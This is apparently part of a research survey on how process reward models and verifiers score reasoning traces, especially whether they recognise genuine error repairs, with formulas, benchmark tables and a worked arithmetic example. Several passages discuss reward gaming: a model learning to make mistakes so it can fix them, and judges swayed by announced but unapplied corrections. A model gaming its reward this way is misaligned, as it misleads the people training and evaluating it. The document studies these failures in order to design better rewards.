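The first part of the step reward measures similarity to the final response. An encoder Φ turns a piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar content have similar vectors. If *s*ₜ is step *t* of the trace and *a*ₜ is the matching step of the final response, the score is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

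$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \operatorname{sim}\bigl(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\bigr)$$

This assumes that the trace and the response have the same number of steps. Real traces are usually much longer than their responses, so the matching is approximate at best.

The second part is a quality score from a judge *J*, a strong language model such as GPT-4o. The judge receives the problem *x*, the earlier steps and the final response, and rates whether the step is logically sound:

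$$r_t^{\text{qual}} = J(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a)$$

Zou and colleagues added this score so that the reward would not penalise complex but useful steps just because they look unlike the final response.

The third part measures coherence with the previous step. It compares the similarity of neighbouring steps with the similarity between the previous step and a set 𝒩 of steps from unrelated traces:

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau\bigr)}$$

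The constant τ sets how much differences in similarity affect the score. A step scores well if it stays on the same topic as the previous step.

The step reward is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights from a softmax, a function that gives larger values larger weights:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_t^{k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(r_t^{k})}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_t^{j})}$$

The highest of the three scores therefore always counts most. This protects valid but unusual steps from a low overall score, but also protects wrong steps that sound right.

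The paper has no worked example of a repaired error, but its formulas imply how one would be scored. The table applies them to Ana's trace with invented component scores, all three on a scale from 0 to 1. The coherence formula has no fixed range, so its score would need rescaling. The last row adds a hypothetical step in which the model considers whether the shop gives a bulk discount and rightly drops the idea because the question mentions none.

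| Step | Similarity | Quality | Coherence | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Notebooks: 18 (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 3. Total: 30 (uses the wrong price) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 4. Notebooks: 15, not 18 (repair) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Discount considered and dropped | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.51 |

Step 2 scores high on similarity because "3 × 5 = 18" and "3 × 5 = 15" are nearly the same text. The step also follows naturally from the price of the pens. Only the quality score reflects the mistake, and the softmax gives that score the smallest weight. A difference of 0.8 in quality between the error and its repair shrinks to 0.07 in the reward. Even a step with a quality score of 0 would get a reward of 0.84 if the other two scores were 1.

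The dropped idea gets the lowest reward in the table, although it contains no error. Its similarity score is low because the final response has no reason to mention a discount, and the change of topic lowers its coherence score. Ana's repair loses little on either score because it is still about notebooks. A model that switched from an algebraic approach to a geometric one would lose more, even if the solution would have failed without the switch.

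### A reward for the strategy

The second reward covers the whole trace. GPT-4o summarises the trace and response as a template, a short list of steps that captures the strategy. Another model then tries to solve the same problem *N* times by following the template. The reward is the share of correct attempts:

$$r^{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[y^{(j)} \text{ is correct}\bigr]$$

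Zou and colleagues used five attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the reward can take only six values.

A template for Ana's trace might list four steps: find the price of the pens, find the price of the notebooks, add them, and subtract the total from 50. Any competent model would get 23 by following it. But the template would probably be the same if the trace had never corrected the notebook price and ended with 20. The trajectory reward would then be 1 for both traces, so only the step rewards could distinguish the repaired trace from the unrepaired one.

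An error in strategy, by contrast, can affect the reward. If the trace omitted the subtraction from 50, its template would probably lead the other model to the wrong answer too. If the trace later corrected the omission, the template could include the missing step, and the reward would rise. The prompt for writing templates lists "correcting mistakes" among the things a step may describe. So this reward can credit the repair of a bad plan, but it hardly detects the repair of an arithmetic error.

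The solver's success rate with a template also depends on how hard the problem is. On an easy problem, the solver may succeed five times out of five with any template, or with none. Subtracting its success rate without a template from its rate with one would measure the strategy's contribution more directly.

### How the rewards combine

ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both rewards by minimising the squared error of its predictions, which have hats in the formula:

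$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat{r}_t^{\text{step}} - r_t^{\text{step}}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}}\bigl(\hat{r}^{\text{final}} - r^{\text{final}}\bigr)^2$$

The two λ weights balance the terms. When the trained model scores a new trace, it averages the predicted step rewards and adds the predicted trajectory reward with a weight α:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{r}_t^{\text{step}} + \alpha\,\hat{r}^{\text{final}}$$

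ReasonFlux-PRM needs the final response to score any step, so it suits finished outputs and cannot guide a search while the model is still thinking. It also averages the step scores, so a step's low score still counts even if the model later repairs that step.

The traces came from OpenThoughts-114K, a public collection of problems paired with DeepSeek-R1's traces and responses. The paper's introduction describes a training set of 10,000 examples, but its appendix describes computing rewards for only 1,000.

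Zou and colleagues do not test recovery directly. They publish scores for two attempts at one problem, and neither contains a repaired error. The task is to maximize 1/*b*² − *a*², and the failed attempt mistakenly minimizes −*a*². The step reward falls from 0.90 to 0.30 at that mistake and stays below 0.30 until the end of the trace. This penalty is harsher than the invented scores above suggest, so the trained PRM may give soundness more weight than the formula implies. In the successful attempt, the solving model rechecks a finished answer and changes nothing, and these steps score between 0.93 and 0.99. The example shows that the PRM can penalize an error and that it gives a redundant check high scores, but not how it scores a check that finds an error.

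### Selecting traces for fine-tuning

The strongest results come from data selection. Zou and colleagues used ReasonFlux-PRM-7B to pick 1,000 traces and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them, as they had done with the older PRMs. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that from human-curated traces and shows how it changed with α, the weight on the trajectory reward.

| Source of the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
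|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human curation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, main result | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |
| α = 0.1 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 81.2 | not reported |
| α = 0.8 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 83.6 | not reported |
| α = 1.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 84.8 | not reported |
| α = 1.5 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 83.2 | not reported |

The gain over human curation is 30 more problems on MATH500 and 12 more of the 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond. A gain on MATH500 appears at every value of α, but no single α produces the main result, which has the AIME 2024 score of one setting and the MATH500 score of another.

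It is also unclear which traces ReasonFlux-PRM chose from. One appendix describes ranking OpenThoughts-114K, while other passages refer to the 59,000 Gemini traces that the older PRMs selected from. If ReasonFlux-PRM chose from DeepSeek-R1's traces in OpenThoughts-114K and its rivals chose from Gemini's, the better source may explain part of its lead. ReasonFlux-PRM also separates the two models' traces much more clearly than the older PRM did, but it learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may partly be recognising their style.

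The ablation suggests that the trajectory reward matters for data selection, since accuracy is lowest on all three tests when α is 0.1. This reward is the component least sensitive to local slips and their repairs. But the experiment can't show which components are necessary, because no version removes the trajectory reward, similarity, quality or coherence. Choosing good training examples may also require little ability to judge repairs, since a clear trace with a sound strategy could be a good example whether or not it contains a corrected slip.

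### Choosing among answers

In best-of-N selection, Zou and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers from the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B selected better answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, Skywork-PRM-7B and a majority vote on the four tests, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3%. They sampled at a low temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more alike and so limits how much a majority vote can help. They also report gains from using the score in reinforcement learning.

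An outside test was less favourable. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward models on answers from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B to 260 problems from six competition sets. The table gives average accuracy across the six sets, in percent.

| Selection method | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.6 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 46.4 |
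| Majority vote | 47.7 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 46.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 46.1 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| TrajSelector | 52.0 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 58.8 |

ReasonFlux-PRM beat the majority vote only with ten samples, where the vote was unusually inaccurate. It performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on ordinary solutions. With 32 samples, it chose the right answer to 115 problems, compared with 119 for the Qwen PRM and 124 for the vote. Training on thinking traces gave it no clear advantage on the kind of output it was meant for.

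### One label for every step

TrajSelector, the method that did best in this comparison, has a much simpler target. Yu and colleagues labelled every step of a trace as right if the final answer was right, and as wrong otherwise. The training set had about 134,000 Qwen3-8B traces, half with right answers and half with wrong ones.

The verifier scores a trace using Qwen3-8B's hidden states instead of the text. A hidden state is a vector that the model computes as it writes, and the verifier takes one at the end of each step. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters turns the sequence of vectors into scores. The idea is that the hidden states already carry information about whether Qwen3-8B's reasoning is going well.

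Copying one label to every step produces many wrong labels, so Yu and colleagues added a third class, a "buffer", to absorb doubtful steps. For each step, the verifier predicts probabilities of right (*p*ʳ), wrong (*p*ʷ) and buffer (*p*ᵇ), which add up to 1. With *y* = 1 for a trace with a right answer and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\,y\log\bigl(p_t^{r}+p_t^{b}\bigr) + (1-y)\log\bigl(p_t^{w}+p_t^{b}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

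The trace's score is the average of *p*ʳ over its steps.

All six steps of Ana's trace would be labeled "right", including the wrong notebook price. The verifier can give step 2 a low probability of being "right", because moving probability from "right" to "buffer" doesn't increase the loss. But the target doesn't identify step 2 as doubtful or step 4 as the repair. The loss would be zero even if the verifier put every step in the buffer. Training evidently didn't produce that result, and the three-class version did better than an ordinary two-class one.

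TrajSelector is therefore an answer predictor that spreads its prediction over the steps. Its lead of 13 problems over the majority vote is a good result for such a small verifier, but it isn't evidence that the verifier recognises repairs. The length limit may also have helped. Yu and colleagues capped each output at 10,000 tokens in both the training data and the tests, which probably cut off some attempts at hard problems. A verifier could do better on the tests just by learning to spot these unfinished traces.

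### Comparing traces that are all correct

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, discarded every trace with a wrong answer and trained their Thinking Reward Model to choose the better of two traces that both reached the right answer. Their early tests had included wrong answers, which gave their judge pairs that were hard to rank, such as a well-organised trace with one minor error and a trace that reached the right answer through illogical shortcuts.

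To compare two traces, a language model first turns each into a graph by deciding which earlier steps each step continues. DeepSeek-V3.2 then makes four comparisons. It uses a summary of each whole graph to judge which trace is better organised and which stays more coherent. It uses only the main path, which is the step with the final answer and everything that step depends on, to judge which path is less repetitive and which has sounder steps. It combines the four verdicts, and Zhang, Li and colleagues keep a pair only if the preference stays the same across repeated comparisons with the traces in both orders.

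This gave 103,000 training pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to assign each trace a score *r* so that the preferred trace scores higher:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The finished model reads the plain trace and needs no graph.

This is the only one of the three targets with explicit instructions about reflection. The judge is prompted to reward reflections that catch errors and structures that close dead ends quickly. It is also prompted to penalise repeated reopening of the same branch, shallow self-talk, and a lack of checking where the problem is complex enough to need it. Ana's trace should therefore beat one that rechecks the notebooks four times before correcting the price. It would probably lose to a clean four-step solution, since the prompts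 favour short paths and sound steps.

The same repaired error can count more or less against Ana's trace, depending on which earlier step a language model links to step 4 in the graph. If step 4 continues from step 1, the wrong price and the wrong total form an abandoned branch, and the comparison of individual steps leaves them out. If step 4 continues from step 3, they lie on the main path and the judge can mark them down.

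On about 1,500 held-out pairs, the Thinking Reward Model agreed with the preference labels 88.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B and 46.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same procedure. The labels seem reasonable, since human experts agreed with 90% of them in a sample of 400 pairs, not counting ties. ReasonFlux-PRM's low score mainly shows that it and the Thinking Reward Model reward different things.

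The reward model also helped choose correct answers, even though its training data contained no wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 44.7% with one sample to 64.0% with 16. With larger models, the gains on AIME 2025 were smaller.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, best of 16 | ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, best of 16 | Thinking Reward Model, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
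| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 78.7 |

Each figure averages five runs on 30 problems, so the leads over ReasonFlux-PRM come to three and four extra correct selections out of 150. The comparison also lacks two baselines, majority vote and picking the shortest trace. The shortest-trace baseline matters because a stuck model often writes a long trace with many restarts, so a reward model could select right answers by preferring tidy traces, without judging whether a particular correction worked. Every training trace ended correctly, so training never required the reward model to distinguish a repair that worked from one that failed.

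All three targets rely on problems with known answers. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) extends trace scoring to open-ended requests, where a good response depends on the user's intentions and the trade-offs between them. It scores the whole trace by the considerations that people's preferences imply, because individual steps are hard to label when there is no single correct answer. Whether an earlier thought was an error can also depend on preference.

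## How can one test whether a verifier recognises a real repair?

A test of repair recognition has to compare traces that fix an error with traces that don't. ProcessBench, the source of many scores reported so far, does not make this comparison. Benchmarks built on longer traces come closer, but they too score verifiers on finding errors rather than on recognising when an error has been fixed.

### Benchmarks that stop at the first error

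*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A verifier must return the position of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. The experts followed the first-error convention and left later steps unlabelled.

The benchmark's F1 score differs from the usual one based on missed cases and false alarms. Let *A*₁ be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and *A*₂ the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1. The score is their harmonic mean:

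$$F_1 = \frac{2A_1A_2}{A_1 + A_2}$$

A verifier that never reports an error has *A*₂ = 1 but *A*₁ = 0, so it scores 0. A verifier that locates 40% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.55.

For Ana's trace, the correct output is step 2 whether or not the model later corrects the notebook price. Suppose one verifier's score falls to 0.10 at step 2 and returns to 0.91 at step 4, while another's falls to 0.10 and stays there. Both get the same credit because both locate the error at step 2. Gan and colleagues evaluated their repair-tracking verifier this way, taking the first step with a validity below 0.5 and ignoring later scores. A verifier can even lose points for recognising a repair, because ProcessBench counts it as wrong if it returns −1 (no error) for a trace whose error was repaired.

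The solutions probably contain few repairs, because the 12 Qwen and Llama models that produced them write short solutions, averaging between five and nine steps. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The models may have repaired some of these errors, but the labels don't distinguish right answers reached by repair from those reached by luck.

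Reading past the first suspicious step can help locate an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step may look fine until its consequences appear, so the first step a verifier rejects may come after the real mistake. The paper's method also checks whether each step is a sound basis for the next. This helps find where an error began but doesn't show whether it was later repaired.

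### Error detection in longer traces

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three reasoning models covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each handle one subtask. Traces averaged 16 sections. Human annotators then recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, helped to reach the answer, or contained an error or a reflection, and whether any reflection was correct.

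About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. That definition can undercount repairs, since a reflection may fix one error in a trace that later fails because of another. He and colleagues also used automatic checks to favour traces that probably contained errors, so the share of useless reflections may be lower in ordinary output.

The verifiers had to find every section with an error, not just the first. Among critic models, which are general language models prompted to look for errors, GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. The best PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with 29.2. The PRMs' F1 scores depend partly on the cut-off, which flagged any section scoring more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of only 2.2, yet the section it scored lowest contained an error in about 32% of traces.

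These results are from early 2025, and judges have improved since. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with a human label for every step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, while the strongest PRMs in the original Hard2Verify study scored between 35 and 60. These scores are the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of right steps passed, so they are not comparable with DeltaBench's. They suggest that a prompted frontier model now detects errors much better than a typical PRM.

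DeltaBench could be used to test whether a verifier recognises a repair, because it labels both errors and reflections. One could check whether the verifier's score rises after a correct reflection and stays low after a useless one. The scores published by He and colleagues use only the error labels.

### How well people agree about repairs

Testing whether a verifier recognises a real repair requires reliable labels, and people often disagree about exactly where an error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* covers 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to 79 difficult physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a reasoning error. In 8 of the 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. Another 7 had errors in side remarks, and 7 had calculation slips too small to change the answer. Only 2 had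 a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

Before the main study, six annotators independently judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement. The project then adopted the strict rule described earlier, which counts a false claim as an error even in an exploratory branch. Disputes remained, and the lead author decided the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer.

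Labelling a repair is harder than labelling an error because annotators have to agree on which claim was wrong, whether the model had committed to it, and whether the later reasoning stopped using it. In the pilot, agreement on which claim was wrong was below half. A benchmark of natural repairs should therefore report agreement on the repair itself and keep disputed cases separate. This dataset has only eight repaired or exploratory cases, which is too few to rank verifiers on.

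The project's scoring also leaves it unclear whether its monitors, the eight language models that judged the solutions, recognised repairs. The project's rule was that the eight repaired or exploratory solutions should be flagged, and monitors without access to the correct answer flagged them 45% of the time on average. A monitor that passed one of these solutions may have missed the error, or detected both the error and its correction. Missing the error seems more likely, because the prompt included an instruction to flag repaired errors too.

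Telling the monitors the correct answer raised their detection of errors by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong answers, but brought no clear gain on the 24 solutions with right answers. When seven of the monitors were instead told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the wrong-answer solutions than when they were given the true answer. A test of repair recognition should therefore withhold the reference answer, because otherwise it may mostly measure whether the verifier can compare two answers.

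### Checking what each step depends on

Software can avoid some of these disputes on puzzles where it can work out the possible moves. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a trace into a tree of intermediate results, with each result attached to the earlier one it depends on. A language model first labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or closing a branch. A fixed program then updates the tree and tests whether each new result follows from the earlier ones and whether a correct solution is still reachable from the current branch.

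One test used traces from Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. In one logic puzzle, the model split the problem into two cases and later wrote a step that contradicted the first case's assumption. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B missed the contradiction, then flagged the step in which the model correctly ruled out that case. A verifier meant to credit repairs should have flagged the contradiction and accepted the later step.

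Four expert annotators reviewed the flagged steps and confirmed 78% of those that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions, compared with 9% of those that the PRM flagged. The comparison disadvantages the PRM because Zhang and colleagues trained it on mathematics solutions, not puzzles. Li and colleagues also made it flag as much text as ARBOR did, so it may have flagged steps that it had scored as acceptable.

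Counting words such as "alternatively" did not show whether a change of direction was justified. Half of the steps it flagged as premature switches left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. Annotators confirmed 32% of ARBOR's flags for premature switches, only slightly more than the 27% for word counting. For these steps, the annotators also saw the line of results that ARBOR had tracked, because one can rarely tell from the text alone whether an abandoned branch could still have worked.

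Three of ARBOR's failure types describe ways in which an apparent repair can be false:

- In a "false verdict", the model checks a result and records an outcome that its own earlier results contradict.
- In a "false rejection", it drops a workable hypothesis for a bad reason.
- In "derive-after-prune", it rejects a hypothesis and then goes on deriving results from it.

The model's own checks also caught fewer than a third of the impossible derivations on each task, so the model never tried to repair many of the errors.

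The method works only for problems with a finite set of possibilities and checkable answers. Li and colleagues tuned the labelling prompts to Qwen3 models. The labelling model was right on at least 89% of reference steps, but mistakes add up over a long trace. If it were right 89% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would label ten steps in a row correctly only 31% of the time.

### A matched test with four versions

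The cleanest test would keep the problem fixed and vary only what happens to the error. Ana's trace can serve as a model if the question instead asks whether 50 pounds is enough. Every version then correctly ends with "yes", so a verifier can't pass the test by checking the answer alone. It could if the question asked how much change she gets, because only the repaired version would end with the right answer.

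| Step | Repaired | Left in | Announced but not applied | False correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pens: 12 | Pens: 12 | Pens: 12 | Pens: 12 |
| 2 | Notebooks: 18 | Notebooks: 18 | Notebooks: 18 | Notebooks: 15 |
| 3 | Total: 30 | Total: 30 | Total: 30 | Total: 27 |
| 4 | Wait, 3 × 5 is 15, not 18 | Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, as before | Wait, 3 × 5 is 15, not 18 | Wait, 3 × 5 is 18, not 15 |
| 5 | 12 + 15 = 27 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 12 + 18 = 30 |
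| 6 | 27 is under 50, so yes | 30 is under 50, so yes | 30 is under 50, so yes | 30 is under 50, so yes |

All four versions have six steps and one "wait", so a verifier can't identify the repair by length or by the cue word. A good verifier should rank the repaired version first and the other three clearly below it, since those three all use the wrong price at the end. There is no strong reason to prefer any particular order among them. A verifier that averages its step scores may rank the false correction second, because the first three steps of that version are sound.

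The step scores are more informative than the final ranking. After step 3, the false-correction version should score highest, because only it has the right total. If it doesn't, the verifier missed the original error, and its later scores are weak evidence of whether it recognises repairs.

The repaired version and the one that announces a fix without applying it are identical through step 4. A verifier that reads from left to right must give them the same scores up to that point, but the scores should differ at step 5. Suppose validity is 0.91 after step 4 in Gan and colleagues' update formula. If the verifier recognises that step 5 of the unrepaired version uses the wrong price again, it might give the step a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05, and validity falls to 0.10. If it checks only that 12 + 18 = 30, it might give a break probability of 0.02 and a repair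 probability of 0.20, and validity stays at 0.91.

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The repaired version scores as low as the one with the error left in | The verifier treats errors as permanent |
| All four versions score high | It checks only the answer, or misses the wrong price |
| The announced fix scores as high as the real one | It credits the announcement without checking which price the later steps use |
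| The false correction scores as high as the real one | It credits any change of mind without checking the arithmetic |

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have tested all four versions. Yang and colleagues compared error-free solutions with self-corrected ones, but had no matching solutions with a failed repair. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports matched edits to traces, but none of the edits repairs an error. Rewording a trace barely changed the scores of two PRMs, which is reassuring, but many traces with corrupted reasoning also kept high scores. When the researchers paired traces with the wrong questions, scores from Skywork's PRM usually fell by about 0.8, while those from Qwen's mostly stayed high.

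An announced fix could realistically fool a judge. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) documents a "superficial reflection bias", in which phrases that imitate reasoning sway reasoning models acting as judges.

Existing labelling rules would also mislabel some of the versions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a model's reasoning and classifies what the model does next. If the model acknowledges a problem without fully correcting it, this counts as self-correction whenever the final answer is right, so the announced but unapplied fix above could pass as a repair. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a check counts as a successful repair only if it replaces an earlier wrong belief with a correct one. The false correction would fail this test, but the rule applies to step 4 alone, so a fix that is not used in step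 5 would still pass.

A full test would need many problems and more realistic mistakes than 3 × 5 = 18. One approach is to take natural traces with a repair that several annotators agree on and edit them to make the other three versions. The edits could leave clues, such as a change of style, so the repaired version should also be reworded without changing its meaning. With 200 problems, the share of pairs that a verifier ranks correctly would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a verifier that cannot tell a real repair from one that is only announced, since it would rank about half the pairs correctly.

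## How can training reward a reflection that works?

A training reward for reflection has to distinguish real repairs from empty ones in every response the model samples, so it can't rely on human annotators. Researchers have instead compared the model's answers before and after a reflection, had a language model grade the reflection, or checked whether the reflection makes a known good answer more likely.

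### Comparing the answers before and after

For this comparison, the model has to commit to an answer before it reflects. Let *c*₀ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define *c*₁ the same way for the answer after the reflection.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model attempt each problem twice. Their method, SCoRe, rewards both attempts for being right and adds a bonus to the second:

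$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

where α is ideally above 1. They added the bonus because ordinary reinforcement learning had improved both attempts but not the difference between them. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by learning to answer correctly the first time and change nothing, and it tended towards the second.

Three later methods give a fixed reward for each outcome. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions about images, with each response containing a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. *M3-AD* (2026) applies to models that inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoFiRE, a method for questions about videos in which the model answers and can then look at more frames. The table shows the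 reward each method gives for the reflection alone.

| Answer before and after | SCoRe | SRPO | M3-AD | CoFiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +α | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Right, then right | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | −α | −0.25 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0, or −0.2 if the answer changes |

SCoRe improved reflection mainly by making the model less likely to replace right answers with wrong ones. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempts at MATH500 and 41.4% on its second. After training, it scored 60.0% and 64.4%. The share of problems where the second attempt made a right answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model had fewer wrong first attempts to correct, and it fixed 14.5% of them, up from 9.7% before training.

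SCoRe may not suit small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe's reward quickly fell to zero on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper's alternative rewards the model for passing even one more test case on the second try, which made training more stable.

SRPO's payments for reflection are equivalent to 0.5*c*₁ − 0.25*c*₀. Wan and colleagues also pay 0.5 for a right first solution, so the total reward for correctness is

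$$0.25\,c_0 + 0.5\,c_1$$

A simple scheme gives a small reward for a correct first answer and a larger one for a correct final answer, with nothing extra for a repair. When Wan and colleagues removed the rewards for reflection, their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests fell from 53.5 to 52.0. But those rewards were the only ones that depended on whether the second solution was correct, so the drop may show only that rewarding the final answer helps.

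M3-AD gives a reward of 1 to a reflection that fixes an error, −0.5 to one that doesn't improve the answer, and 0 to a response without a reflection. If a share *f* of reflections fix an error and none spoil a right answer, the average reward for reflecting is *f* − 0.5(1 − *f*), which is positive only when *f* is above one third. The separate reward for accuracy lowers this threshold somewhat. But *First Try Matters* found that in most cases under 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and at that rate M3-AD's reward would train a model to stop reflecting.

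*M3-AD* also reports trying three looser reward schemes, two of which gave +0.5 for reflections that changed nothing. All three tended to produce redundant reflections. The evidence that the stricter reward improves accuracy is mixed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, adding it to the accuracy reward alone lowered defect-detection accuracy from 77.7% to 74.3%, but adding it when a reward for consistent output was also in place raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. The stricter reward is also unusually easy to earn on this task, because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always makes it right.

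### Separate credit for the first answer

Lin and colleagues show why rewarding improvement alone can be harmful. Suppose the model's first answers are right with probability *A*, and reflection fixes a share ρ of the wrong ones and spoils a share δ of the right ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[c_1] = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)A, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c_1-c_0] = \rho - (\rho+\delta)A$$

With ρ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, a 10-point rise in first-answer accuracy raises final accuracy by 6 points but lowers the measured improvement by 4. Rewarding only improvement would therefore discourage correct first answers, and a model might learn to make mistakes so that it can fix them.

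CoFiRE avoids this by rewarding the first answer and the reflection separately. The tokens of the first answer get a reward only if that answer is right, and the tokens of the reflection get the rewards in the table. If the first answer is wrong and the reflection repairs it, training discourages the wrong answer and encourages the repair. Ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward would give both parts the same credit.

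Lin and colleagues trained a model with a reward for the final answer plus a bonus for corrections. On one video benchmark, first-answer accuracy barely changed, from 60.4% to 60.3%, while final accuracy rose from 60.1% to 60.8%. Giving the first answer its own credit raised first-answer accuracy to 61.0% and final accuracy to 61.6%. These gains are small and come from single training runs. The full method reached 64.2% and 64.5%, but it also includes several other changes to training.

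When Lin and colleagues raised the penalty from 1.5 to 2.0 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, the model looked for new frames a third less often and its final accuracy fell.

None of these four methods would detect the repair in Ana's trace. Her model corrects the notebook price in step 4, before it has answered the question, so there is no wrong answer to compare with the final 23. A change from wrong to right also doesn't prove that the model found its mistake, because it may just have solved the problem again.

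### Having a judge read the reflection

A judge can assess a correction made in the middle of a trace. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, first fine-tuned models on their own critiques, keeping only critiques that reached the right answer. They then trained the models with a method called RLERR, in which a strong language model such as GPT-4o reads the question and the whole trace. The judge finds the places where the model checks itself, works out whether the checked step was right, and gives the trace a single score *R* from 0 to 10. Training maximises the expected score:

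$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(q,y)\bigr]$$

where *y* is the response that the model π with parameters θ writes to question *q*. The experiments combine this score with an outcome reward, although the formula leaves that out.

The judge applies five principles, starting with the most basic:

- **Truthfulness:** the reflection judges the earlier step correctly.
- **Constructiveness:** it proposes a valid correction or a specific next step.
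- **Specificity:** it says exactly where or why the reasoning went wrong.
- **Substantiveness:** it involves a real check, such as deriving a formula again.
- **Information gain:** it opens a new path or breaks a repetitive loop, instead of restating what the model has already written.

A reflection that fails on truthfulness caps the score at 2, however long or detailed it is. The table shows how the scale would probably apply to variants of Ana's trace.

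| Score | What the reflection does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a right step wrong, or a wrong step right | "Wait, 3 × 5 is 18, not 15" |
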